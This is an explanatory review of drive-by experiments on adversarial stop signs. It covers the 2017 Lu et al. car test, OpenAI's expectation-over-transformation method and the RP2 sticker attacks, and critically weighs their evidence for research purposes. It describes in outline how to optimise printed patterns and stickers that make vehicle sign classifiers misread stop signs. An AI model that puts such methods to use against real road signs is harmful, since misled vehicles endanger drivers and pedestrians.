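# Drive-by and moving-camera experiments on adversarial road objects

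## How a drive-by test works

In a drive-by test, a camera on a moving vehicle films a road object, most often a stop sign, that researchers have altered to mislead image-recognition software. The researchers then run the video frames through a recognition model and count how often the model misses or mislabels the object. They have run such tests since 2017 because a sign that misleads a model in one photograph may not do so in the hundred or so frames that a car records while approaching it, as the sign's apparent size, angle and lighting change.

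Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, use the term "operational envelope" for the set of viewing conditions under which a fixed pattern works. They find that a pattern that works in the view its designer used often fails outside a narrow range of distances and angles. A car approaching a sign passes through a particular series of views, so the danger depends on how many of those views, and which ones, fall inside the envelope.

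### Objects, classifiers and detectors

An adversarial object is a physical object altered so that image-recognition software misreads or misses it. One example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers. Yan and Yin's survey of the field, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), divides attacks by their aim. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label or, with road signs, no label at all.

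The software under test is either a classifier or a detector. A classifier gives one label to an image already cropped to the object, so a person or another program has to find the object first. Given a cropped image of a stop sign, it might return "stop" or, wrongly, "yield". A detector searches a whole street scene and draws a labelled box around each object it finds. Two families of detector recur in this literature. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each region. YOLO is faster because it predicts boxes and labels together from a grid laid over the image.

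A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if no box overlaps the sign, if the box has the wrong label, or if the box fits badly. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, the area the drawn and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1, and evaluations often require at least 0.5.

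Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, gave a reason to expect detectors to be harder to mislead than classifiers that receive cropped images. They were writing during that year's dispute over whether altered signs threatened cars at all. They argued that cropping removes much of what makes an approach difficult for the attacker. The road-sign classifiers in question took images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a distant sign was enlarged to that size and a near one was shrunk to it. The classifier therefore received a sign of almost constant size, and only the sharpness varied. A detector's boxes land slightly off the object, by a different amount each time, and pixels outside the box can influence the label, so an altered pattern has to work despite these effects. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune.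 They also remarked that a road-sign classifier has little use except as a component of a detector, because cars rarely receive pictures that consist mostly of a road sign.

Both kinds of model attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label, and testers discard labels that score below a chosen confidence threshold. If a detector labels an altered sign "stop sign" with a score of 0.4, the sign counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5 but detected at 0.3. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) chose 0.3 instead of their software's default of 0.5 to make it harder for their attacks to succeed. A lower threshold does make hiding a sign harder, but its effect on a targeted attack is less clear, because it also admits weak detections with the attacker's chosen label. Wu and colleagues also use 0.3, and they point out that in a real car a low threshold lets through weak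 false detections in the background along with the weak true ones.

A test needs a control, which is a clean (unaltered) sign filmed under the same conditions, because models also miss ordinary signs, particularly small ones. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed a clean stop sign and ran the video through YOLO v2, by then an old detector. It found the sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and in none beyond 20 metres. If that detector missed a stickered sign at 30 metres, the stickers would not be the cause.

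### How large the sign appears

The size of the sign in the image follows from the pinhole model of a camera, in which light passes through a single point and forms similar triangles on either side of it:

s = fL / D

A sign of real size L at distance D has size s = fL/D in the image, where f is the focal length and both s and f are in pixels. With a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres across, close to the common American size, appears about 23 pixels wide at 45 metres. It is 35 pixels wide at 30 metres, 70 at 15 metres and more than 260 at 4 metres. Halving the distance doubles the size, so most of the growth comes near the end of the approach.

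The stickers, like the sign, look smaller from farther away. A sticker 10 centimetres wide covers about 9 pixels at 15 metres but only about 3 at 45 metres, and its fine detail disappears well before it shrinks that far. Many detectors then reduce the whole frame before processing it. The early YOLO described by Lu and colleagues takes an input 448 pixels wide, so the 23-pixel sign in a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to about 5 pixels. At that size, little remains of the pattern meant to mislead the detector, and the stop sign itself is hard to detect.

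As a car drives past a sign, the viewing angle changes along with the distance. If the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the line from camera to sign is at about 4 degrees to the road at 45 metres, 11 degrees at 15 metres and 37 degrees at 4 metres. Wang and colleagues criticised earlier researchers for driving or walking the camera straight at the sign and turning the sign by hand to imitate other angles. They moved their own camera along the lane, with the sign at the roadside.

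A computer can simulate a drive-by test by shrinking and tilting a picture of the altered sign and pasting it into street scenes. Yuan and Zhang compared this method with photographs of real printed patterns in seven scenes. The two agreed 93.54% of the time overall, but in close views from the side, which a car gets just before it passes a sign, the pasted version could predict a high success rate where the printed pattern almost never worked. Their alternative, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the real scene with the pattern attached to the surface, agreed with the photographs 99.30% of the time. The pinhole relation also has a limitation, because it leaves out the blur that motion adds at higher speeds.

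### How many frames an approach gives

An approach is one drive towards an object, from the point where a model could first detect it until the vehicle passes it. The number of frames recorded during any part of an approach is the frame rate times the distance covered, divided by the speed. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car takes 2.2 seconds to go from 45 metres to 15 metres away from the object. A camera that records 24 frames per second takes about 54 frames in that time, while one that records 2 per second takes only 4 or 5. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) recorded from a car at 2 frames per second in July 2017 for *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*.

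The stretch ends 15 metres from the sign because a car travelling at 30 mph needs roughly that distance to stop under hard braking. The example puts the sign at the stop line, so 15 metres is the braking point, the last distance from the line at which the car can still stop in time. Frames taken closer to the sign come too late to help the car stop.

Putting the two formulas together shows how unevenly an approach samples the sizes of the sign. If the camera starts at distance D₀, moves at speed v and records η frames per second, then by the time the sign has grown to s pixels it has recorded

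F = (D₀ − fL/s) × η/v

frames. Wang and colleagues differentiate this with respect to s and get ηfL/(vs²), so the number of frames at a given size falls with the square of that size. In the example, half of the 54 frames show the sign between 23 and 35 pixels wide, and the other half cover the whole range from 35 to 70. A laboratory test that spread its images evenly over those sizes would put only a quarter of them in the smaller bracket. It would under-represent the distant views which make up half of the real approach.

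Neighbouring frames also look much alike. At 30 mph and 24 frames per second, the car moves 56 centimetres between frames, and far less at parking-lot speed. The three videos that Chen and colleagues scored contain 405, 445 and 367 frames, each from a drive that began about 61 metres out. At 24 frames per second, this implies that the car averaged 7 to 9 mph and moved roughly 15 centimetres per frame. At 30 mph, the same stretch would have given about 109 frames. The roughly 400 frames in each video come from one drive, on one day, in one light, so they are nowhere near 400 independent trials.

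### The parts of a test

Every drive-by test combines an altered object, a control, a camera, a driving speed, a starting distance, a way of sampling frames, a model and a scoring rule. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) proposed the drive-by test as a second stage, after still photographs from fixed positions, because the field had no standard method. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (*DARTS*, 2018) and Chen and colleagues soon ran their own versions with quite different settings.

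| | Eykholt and colleagues | Sitawarin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Stop sign with a poster or stickers | Printed signs and logos, 30 × 30 inches | Printed stop sign with a pattern in the red area |
| Camera | Smartphone on the car | GoPro behind the windshield | iPhone 8 Plus on the windshield |
| Start | About 250 feet (76 m) | About 25 m | About 200 feet (61 m) |
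| Speed | 0–20 mph | About 10 mph | 5–15 mph |
| Frames scored | Every 10th | Every 5th | All |
| Model | Classifier, on frames cropped by hand | Search for round shapes, then a classifier | Detector (Faster R-CNN) |

As a control, Eykholt and colleagues filmed the clean sign on separate drives and attributed errors to the stickers only in views where the model classified the clean sign correctly. Chen and colleagues instead placed a purchased stop sign next to the altered one, so both appear in the same frame under the same light and frames from two drives don't need to be matched.

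Sampling began because Eykholt and colleagues expected that a car could not classify every frame. They classified every 10th frame and saw no significant change when they tried every 15th. Computing speed is less of a limit now. Wu and colleagues report that a small YOLO model runs at 66.9 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer built for vehicles and robots.

None of the three tests went above 20 mph, whereas Wang and colleagues give 25 to 35 mph as the common range on American roads with stop signs. Slow driving is safer for the experimenters and yields more and sharper frames. It isn't obvious in advance whether sharper frames help the pattern or the detector. The choice of model matters at least as much as speed, because an object may work only on the model its designers had access to. Its effect on any other model is called transfer.

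Testers of a production car usually cannot access the model's output for each frame, so they read the dashboard instead. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) started each run about 50 metres away, farther than the car could detect a clean sign, drove at 5 mph and repeated each set-up three times. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) had each car pass the altered sign ten times. Results are counted by pass, and although three or ten passes make a small sample, each pass is a complete trial.

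Attack success can be measured per frame or over a whole approach. The per-frame success rate is the share of video frames in which the model misses or mislabels the altered object. An attack succeeds at the approach level if the system fails to register the object in time to act on it. The per-frame rate does not determine the approach-level result, because it does not depend on the order of the frames. For example, a camera car driving at a steady 30 mph from 45 metres to 4 metres from an altered stop sign might record 54 frames before the braking point and about 20 after it. If the detector finds the sign in only 20 of these frames, the per-frame success rate is about 73%. When those 20 frames come immediately before the braking point, the detector finds the sign from about 26 metres, early enough for the car to stop even if its software waits for several detections before accepting a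 sign. If they all come after the braking point, the rate is the same but the car runs the stop sign.

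## The July 2017 car test in which altered stop signs were still detected

In July 2017 Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They wanted to know whether a pattern that makes a detector miss a stop sign in one photograph still works from a moving car. The existing evidence came from close range. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had printed altered images on office paper, photographed them indoors from roughly straight ahead, and found that many still misled a classifier. Lu and colleagues objected that such tests omit camera movement.

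"NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles" describes two tests. The researchers photographed printed signs from two fixed distances, then drove towards printed signs on a road. They concluded from both tests that the adversarial patterns of the time would rarely cause problems for a moving car. I think that is probably right about the patterns they built, but their data support it less firmly than the title suggests.

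### How they altered the signs

Lu and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs by three methods, aiming some alterations at a classifier and others at the YOLO detector. The fast sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts each pixel in its error-increasing direction, all by the same amount. The iterative method takes many smaller steps of this kind and recalculates the directions after each one. L-BFGS, named after a standard numerical routine, searches for the smallest overall change that produces a wrong output.

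Researchers call the largest permitted change in a pixel's value ε (epsilon). Kurakin and colleagues printed images with an ε of at most 16, on a scale from 0 to 255, so the alteration looked like faint noise. Lu and colleagues used much larger values, which favours the attacker, and report that smaller values worked even less well on physical signs. They acknowledge that the larger values make their numbers hard to compare with anyone else's.

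### The destruction rate

To measure how many alterations survived printing and photography, Lu and colleagues used the destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues had introduced. The calculation starts with the images that a model recognises when clean and gets wrong when altered, while both versions are still files on a computer. The experimenter prints the altered versions, photographs them and runs the photographs through the model. The destruction rate is the share that the model now gets right. As a formula:

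d = Σ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(Aₖ)] · C(T(Aₖ)) / Σ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(Aₖ)]

Here Xₖ is the k-th clean image, Aₖ is its altered version and T(Aₖ) is the photograph of the altered print. C equals 1 if the model recognises the object and 0 if it doesn't, and both sums run over all the images. Suppose a model recognises the stop sign in 40 of 50 clean photographs, and the alteration makes it miss 25 of those 40. If it recognises 20 of those 25 once they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 20/25, or 80%, and a higher rate means the printed alterations fool the car's model less often.

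The destruction rate formula ignores the errors that printing and photography cause on clean images. In one batch, Kurakin and colleagues' classifier recognised every clean image on screen but only 81.8% of them on paper. Even if the camera had completely removed the adversarial pattern, the destruction rate for that batch would have been about 82%, because the formula counts any altered print the model fails to recognise as a surviving attack. Yuan and Zhang account for this with "attack gain", which is the failure rate on altered objects minus the failure rate on clean ones in the same views.

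### Printed signs at 0.5 and 1.5 metres

Lu and colleagues' best evidence that distance weakens a pattern comes from photographing their prints at 0.5 metres and 1.5 metres. Tripling the distance shrinks the sign to a third of its width in the image and a ninth of its area. For the iterative method against YOLO, the destruction rate, which is the share of patterns that worked on screen but failed on paper, rose from 32% to 86%.

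For the fast sign method against the classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as distance increased. This is a large exception, since Lu and colleagues summarise the rate as high in most cases and increasing with distance. The pattern may have worked better from farther away, possibly because the fast method makes coarser patterns than the iterative one, and coarse patterns remain effective more often when photographed. In Kurakin and colleagues' photographs of randomly chosen images, at an ε of 16, the destruction rate was 12.5% for the fast method and 40.4% for their basic iterative method. But the classifier may also have become worse at recognising any stop sign from 1.5 metres, and the destruction rate can't separate the two explanations.

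A further difficulty is that YOLO found the clean stop sign in only 30% of the original photographs and in 28% of the prints at 1.5 metres. In one case Lu and colleagues illustrate, it detected the clean sign and every altered version from 0.5 metres but none of them from 1.5 metres.

So the 86% describes less than a third of the photographs, and of those only the ones where the alteration had worked on screen. When a detector barely finds a sign, a slight change of light or focus can flip the result in either direction. But clean detection at 1.5 metres was almost as good as on the original files. If YOLO found mostly the same signs both times, the destruction rate could not have gone much above 93% (28 divided by 30). The measured 86% is close to that ceiling, so the iterative pattern had lost most of its effect on the stop signs YOLO could detect at all.

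The laboratory distances don't translate directly into road distances, because the apparent size of the sign depends on the size of the print. A printed stop sign 10 centimetres wide, photographed from 0.5 metres, looks as large as a full-size sign just under 4 metres away. Photographed from 1.5 metres, it looks as large as one about 11 metres away. A car travelling at 30 mph could not stop in time from either of these road distances. A larger print would look like a full-size sign that was even closer.

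### The drive

For the road test, Lu and colleagues printed two stop signs and their altered versions, eight images in all, on two 34-by-44-inch posters. They printed a further image and its altered versions on two more posters of the same size. They cut out the signs and fixed them to a real stop sign one at a time. A Logitech C922 Pro webcam on the windshield of a Lincoln MKZ fed a computer in the car, which ran darkflow, an open-source version of YOLO, in real time. They drove towards the sign several times with different prints attached, recording 2 frames per second.

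YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one case it labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and "stop sign" in the rest. Lu and colleagues attribute this to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors. They report that the altered and clean prints gave similar results in the other cases. This comparison is the test's main strength, because the clean prints came from the same printer and hung on the same post.

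The paper gives no totals for runs or frames, so readers cannot calculate a per-frame success rate or its uncertainty. It also omits the car's speed and the distances at which the detector first found each sign. The results are a qualitative comparison with one counted exception.

The paper reports that the detector found every print, clean or altered, later than it found a real stop sign, and attributes this to the prints being smaller, blurrier and less reflective. The size effect alone could be large. If each of the first two posters held four signs of equal size, each sign was at most about 17 inches (43 centimetres) across, compared with 30 inches for a common American stop sign. A detector that first finds the full-size sign at 30 metres would then first find the print at about 17 metres. As the car drives from there to 4 metres away, a camera taking 2 frames per second would capture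 about six frames at 10 mph and two at 30 mph.

The drive recorded too few frames to be a good test for a pattern that works only within a narrow range of distances. At 10 mph the car moves 2.2 metres between frames. If a pattern worked over a stretch 1 metre long, a drive at that speed would have less than a 50% chance of recording a frame inside it. At 30 mph the chance would be about 15%. The two frames in which the detector reported a sports ball might be detector noise, as Lu and colleagues believe, or a brief effect of the pattern. Repeated runs with the same print at a higher frame rate could have shown which.

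### Why a narrow range of distances would protect a car

Lu and colleagues explain their results by how a camera samples a pattern. Because the camera has a fixed resolution, the same print produces a different arrangement of pixels at each distance. Several details merge into one pixel from far away, while one detail spreads over many pixels from very near. An attacker who computes a pattern for one arrangement has no reason to expect it to work for the others. Lu and colleagues therefore predict that a car will misread an altered stop sign only within a small range of distances and detect it from the rest.

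The researchers who set out to defeat this argument accepted its starting point, that patterns made with standard techniques fail when the viewpoint varies. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, took an image of a cat altered to read as a desktop computer and found that a zoom of 1.002 was enough to restore the correct label. For a camera 10 metres from an object, moving 2 centimetres closer produces the same change in size. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites Lu and colleagues as part of the evidence for this weakness.

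The same argument applies to viewing angle, though with much less evidence. In a second laboratory experiment, Lu and colleagues moved a camera around a clean stop sign and a version altered by the fast sign method. YOLO recognised both from 20 centimetres to 2 metres away. But at around 20 centimetres, it labelled the altered sign "toilet" from one angle, though it still recognised the clean one. A pattern that needs one exact angle would work only briefly during an approach. Lu and colleagues call this a simple experiment and leave a thorough test of angle to future work.

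The car's movement matters only because it changes the distance and angle to the sign. Somebody walking up to the sign with a phone would collect the same series of views. Lu and colleagues neither varied the speed nor argued that motion blur protects a car, so their result does not show that a fast car is safer from altered signs than a slow one, though it is sometimes taken to mean that.

Because the range is narrow, Lu and colleagues propose a rolling majority vote, in which the car's software keeps the labels from the last several frames and acts on the most common one. They add that attacks are weaker at a distance, so the vote should start with many correct frames once the detector can pick up the sign. These would then outvote a short run of wrong labels later in the approach.

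The stretch of road over which a pattern must work to change the result of a vote depends on the frame rate and the speed. At 24 frames per second and 30 mph, a vote over 11 frames covers about 6 metres. Six wrong frames are a majority, so the pattern has to work over roughly 3 metres. At 10 mph the same six frames cover only about 1 metre, so a pattern that works over a shorter range can be enough. Speed therefore affects the vote, although it plays no part in the argument about distance. At the road test's 2 frames per second, the vote would hardly be usable, because three frames cover 20 metres at 30 mph. If the two sports-ball frames were consecutive, they would have been a majority in a three-frame vote.

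Later work supports pooling frames. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) describes majority voting as common in the object-detection software of autonomous cars. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied trackers, which link detections across frames into the path of one object. They found that an attack aimed only at the detector needs a success rate above 98% to affect the tracker's output. They also designed an attack on the tracker, which succeeded nearly every time after altering three frames on average. Pooling means an ordinary attack must fool the detector in more frames, but an attacker who knows the pooling rule can work around it.

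### Where the argument is weak

Lu and colleagues tested three methods that each compute an alteration for one image at one size and one angle, so it is not surprising that the alterations fail at others. An attacker can instead optimise one pattern over many simulated distances and angles, and other researchers were doing so within days of the paper's appearance. A drive with single-view patterns can't show how well the best possible pattern would work.

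Lu and colleagues concede that their attack on YOLO was also weaker than it needed to be. In the version they described in a follow-up paper that October, YOLO divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and made separate predictions for each cell. A distant stop sign occupies one or two of the 49 cells, but the attack tried to disturb the entire output, including the positions of boxes around empty road and sky. Much of the permitted change to the image therefore went toward altering predictions unrelated to the sign. They proposed attacking only the stop-sign score in future.

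Their explanation of the road result also fits the narrow-range argument less well than it first appears. They write that the sign left the frame before the camera came close enough to pick up the perturbation. If so, the car never entered a harmful stretch, so the drive didn't show it passing through a short one and recovering. That would be good for the driver, because no vote is needed if the pattern is invisible until the car is almost level with the sign. But the drive is then weak evidence about whether voting works, since there were almost no wrong frames to outvote.

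The proposal has a further problem. A majority vote works best on random errors, which tend to cancel out over several frames. Lu and colleagues recommend taking several pictures in the same setting to tell the effect of a pattern from ordinary detector error, because detector errors are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". Consistent errors occur in consecutive frames, and a long enough run of them produces a wrong majority. The proposal therefore depends entirely on the harmful range being short, and the drive did not measure its length.

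The vote also works only if the detector finds clean signs in most frames. At the sizes where YOLO found 28% of the clean prints, a majority vote would usually return "no sign" even without an attack. This comparison is loose, because the 28% comes from many different photographs, whereas a car sees the same sign repeatedly. Still, Lu and colleagues expect the vote to build up a lead in the early frames, when the sign is smallest and the detector performs worst.

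Later measurements mostly agree with Lu and colleagues that patterns weaken with distance. Yuan and Zhang photographed signs and household objects with printed patterns optimised over many transformations. In nearly head-on pictures, a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label about 61% of the time from 1 to 3 metres and 25% of the time from farther away. In a separate comparison in reconstructed scenes, patterns made without such optimisation had almost no effect from views other than the one used to design them, which is close to what Lu and colleagues had claimed.

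Experiments on detecting people show a similar trend. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres from printed patterns. One reason, according to Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, is that the changes that make a pattern work at one distance conflict with those that make it work at another. In tests on life-size cut-outs of people, reported in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the patterns generally weakened with distance but sometimes showed large spikes in effect. Detection of the unaltered cut-outs also worsened with distance, so the clean-sign problem of 2017 remains.

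This doesn't settle whether the range of distances at which a sign fools a detector is harmless in practice, because that depends on where the range falls as well as how wide it is. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres, and the sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres. The sign was made with Chen and colleagues' method, which does optimise over viewpoints. A car travelling at 30 mph can still stop from either distance, so detecting the sign there would still be useful.

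### The title and the conclusion

Lu and colleagues are more careful in the text than in the title. They limit their conclusion to existing methods, their own dataset and a controlled experiment, and call the evidence preliminary. They write that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". In the abstract, they leave open whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. They argue that adversarial examples would probably become a curiosity with little practical impact only if such a pattern proved impossible.

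Other researchers disagreed about what the data meant before anyone had produced a better pattern. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow, then at Google and who co-authored the printed-photo tests, said that the altered images "do clearly interfere" with the detector. The laboratory results at half a metre support him, since about two thirds of the iterative patterns still worked against YOLO, but the road results do not. Forsyth told the same reporter that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

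Eykholt and colleagues summarised the July paper as showing that current detectors "cannot be attacked", which is more than Lu and colleagues had shown. In their October paper, Lu and colleagues restated the July result more narrowly, saying that they themselves had not produced a physical example that fooled a detector, a claim the experiment does support.

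## The 2017 replies and the stickers that misled a classifier from a moving car

Lu and colleagues had left open whether anyone could make a pattern that misleads a model from most distances and angles. OpenAI published one within days. In a post dated 17 July 2017, Athalye presented altered pictures of a cat that a classifier kept mislabelling as their size and angle changed, and wrote that they challenged the previous week's claim that self-driving cars would be hard to trick. The experiment involved no car, road sign or detector. Later that summer, researchers at four American universities ran a test with altered stop signs and a moving car, also using classifiers.

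### How OpenAI made a pattern that survives zooming

Athalye first confirmed the weakness that Lu and colleagues had described, using the cat picture that lost its false label after a zoom of 0.2%. Athalye told Quartz that the researchers then wondered whether a determined attacker could overcome this weakness. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University, who had worked on adversarial examples for years, told the same reporter that an attacker would probably do so by designing the pattern for several angles from the start.

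An ordinary attack adjusts a picture until the classifier mislabels that exact picture. Athalye randomly rescaled the picture before it reached the classifier, and adjusted it until the classifier gave the false label across the different scales. A second version added random rotations, sideways shifts, noise and changes in overall brightness. The test then used new random transformations, so the pattern could not succeed by fitting only those used to design it. In one variant, Athalye changed only the pixels of the cat in the picture, which is closer to attacking a road sign, where the attacker can't control the background.

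*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the paper behind the post, calls the method expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and y is the label the attacker wants. T is a set of transformations, such as zooms and rotations, each with a probability, and t is one of these transformations. t(x′) is the altered image as the camera might see it, and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's label for that view. The function d measures how different the altered and original images look in the same view, and λ sets how heavily a visible difference counts against the pattern. E is the average over all the transformations.

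The logarithm makes the search concentrate on the views where the pattern fails. Suppose one pattern gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.9 in nine views out of ten and 0.0001 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.6 in all ten. The first has the higher average probability, but its average logarithm is about −1.02, against −0.51 for the second, so the search ranks the second higher. The second pattern misleads the classifier in all ten views, because no other label can have a probability above 0.4.

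No computer can average over every possible zoom and rotation, so at each step the program draws a new random batch of them, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the average for that batch, and adjusts the image slightly.

For the paper, the researchers made 1,000 altered images this way, each with a randomly chosen false label, and tested every one under 1,000 random transformations. The classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average. It gave that label to the unaltered images only 0.01% of the time under the same transformations, so the patterns caused the errors. This comparison was needed because the classifier recognised the unaltered images only 70.0% of the time. Counting any wrong label as a success would have included many errors caused by the transformations alone.

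Like a per-frame success rate, the 96.4% does not show where the failures occur. A pattern that fails in 4% of draws might fail occasionally at every size or every time at one size.

The researchers also applied the method to solid objects by treating the computer rendering of a textured shape as one more transformation. They had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed with altered colours and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier gave the turtle the attacker's chosen label, "rifle", in 82 photographs, another wrong label in 16 and the correct label in 2. It gave the baseball the attacker's chosen label, "espresso", in 59, another wrong label in 31 and the correct label in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

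*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* reports that making an attack work across a wider range of transformations, such as changes in viewpoint, generally requires a larger change to the object. By the paper's measure of visible difference per pixel, the simulated solid objects needed about 100 times as much change as the flat images. A pattern meant to work over a car's whole approach will therefore tend to be easier for people to notice.

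These results were good evidence against the general argument that a moving camera is safe because any pattern works only in a narrow range of views. They didn't show that anyone could mislead a detector searching a street scene, the case Lu and colleagues had tested. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* describes its results as conclusive proof of a practical concern for real-world systems. That claim is too strong for tests of a classifier given pictures of one object.

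### Stickers designed from photographs of the sign

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, an early version of the paper by Eykholt and colleagues that proposed the drive-by test, with the authors in a different order. They objected that Athalye's printed pictures included the background, showed complicated objects in which a pattern is easy to hide, and had been tested only under laboratory conditions. A stop sign is mostly flat red, which makes a pattern harder to hide, and an attacker can't change the background behind it.

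For their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), the researchers took 34 photographs of a clean sign from various distances and angles and in various lights. A program then searched for a single pattern that, when added to all the photographs, pushed the classifier towards the attacker's label on average. The 2018 conference version of the paper also adds synthetic views, made by randomly cropping the photographs, changing their brightness and distorting their shape.

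To keep the pattern on the sign, the program multiplied it by a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the image. The zeros erased any change outside the permitted area, which was the whole octagon for a full-size poster and a smaller area for stickers. The search also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

The researchers tried two sticker designs. One spelled "LOVE HATE" and was meant to pass for graffiti. For the other, they first ran the search over the whole octagon with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, and the changes clustered in a few small regions. They took these to be the regions that influence the classifier most and covered them with black and white rectangles. They describe the result as abstract art.

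Evtimov and colleagues then adjusted the stickers by hand. White areas on ordinary paper did not appear fully white in the camera's pictures, so they switched to photo paper. Shrinking pictures taken from far away or at steep angles blended the stickers with the red around them, so they made every sticker larger than the program had specified. They credit the reported success rates to these adjustments. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who has complete access to the classifier and can correct a pattern after seeing it fail.

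The two classifiers were small. The researchers knew of no public classifier for American signs, so they trained one, LISA-CNN, on 4,083 images of 17 kinds of sign. It classified 91% of test images correctly, but it labels every image as one of those 17 signs, even if the image shows none of them. The second, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on a German collection in which the researchers had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and it classified 95.7% of test images correctly.

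### From still photographs to the parking lot

In the first stage, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the second, they filmed some of the signs from a car. A result counts as a success in this table only if the classifier gave the attacker's label, which was "Speed Limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "Speed Limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN.

| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Sampled video frames |
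|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| "LOVE HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | No drive reported |
| Rectangular stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Rectangular stickers, second design | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The stickers in the photographs did not get weaker with distance, unlike most of the patterns in Lu and colleagues' laboratory and in later work. The "LOVE HATE" stickers failed five times, all at 10 feet or closer, and worked in all seven views from 15 feet or farther. The second set of rectangles failed in only three views, all from an angle. From straight ahead it worked at every distance, and the classifier's confidence in "Speed Limit 80" was always at least 0.88.

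Cropping explains much of this. With the 1,400-pixel focal length used in earlier examples, a 30-inch sign is about 87 pixels wide at 40 feet. It doesn't shrink to the classifiers' input size of 32 pixels until the camera is roughly 110 feet away. The classifier therefore received about the same detail from all 15 positions, and its input showed almost none of the effect of distance that had interfered so much with Lu and colleagues' patterns.

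All 15 photographed positions are also too close for a car travelling at 30 mph to stop in time. Evtimov and colleagues give the minimum stopping distance as about 45 feet from that speed and 5 feet from 10 mph. Evidence that the stickers could mislead a classifier early enough to matter therefore had to come from the test in a moving car.

The researchers drove a straight course in a mostly empty parking lot while a team member held the sign in place. They filmed with a smartphone from about 250 feet away until they had passed the sign, driving at up to 20 mph, and gave the classifier every tenth frame, cropped by hand. The control for LISA-CNN was two consecutive videos of a clean stop sign, and it labelled every sampled frame correctly.

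That control is a strength. Lu and colleagues' detector missed most clean signs at some sizes, which made its errors on altered signs hard to interpret. Here the clean sign produced no errors, so nearly all of the 84.8% must come from the stickers. But the researchers tested only the designs that had done well in the photographs from the car. The "LOVE HATE" stickers, which succeeded in 10 of 15 photographs, might have given a much lower figure.

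Each percentage comes from a small sample of frames, recorded on one or two approaches in one parking lot. That may be less driving than the protocol suggests. Evtimov and colleagues write that they sampled from two consecutive recordings per test. At 30 frames per second, a common phone setting, two drives from 250 feet at no more than 20 mph would have produced at least 51 sampled frames. Each test had between 32 and 37, which would fit a single drive at an average of about 15 mph, or parts of two drives.

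### Where the failed frames were

Evtimov and colleagues found that the car was less than about 5 feet from the sign in the frames where the rectangular stickers failed. They point out that this is too late for a car to react. They had designed the stickers for distances of 5 feet and more, and suggest that adding closer photographs to the search would fix the problem.

Over the whole approach, the stickers worked better than their 84.8% per-frame success rate. The classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in the sampled frames until the last few feet. A car that depended on it would have run the stop sign. The five correct frames lowered the per-frame rate but would have given the car no usable warning.

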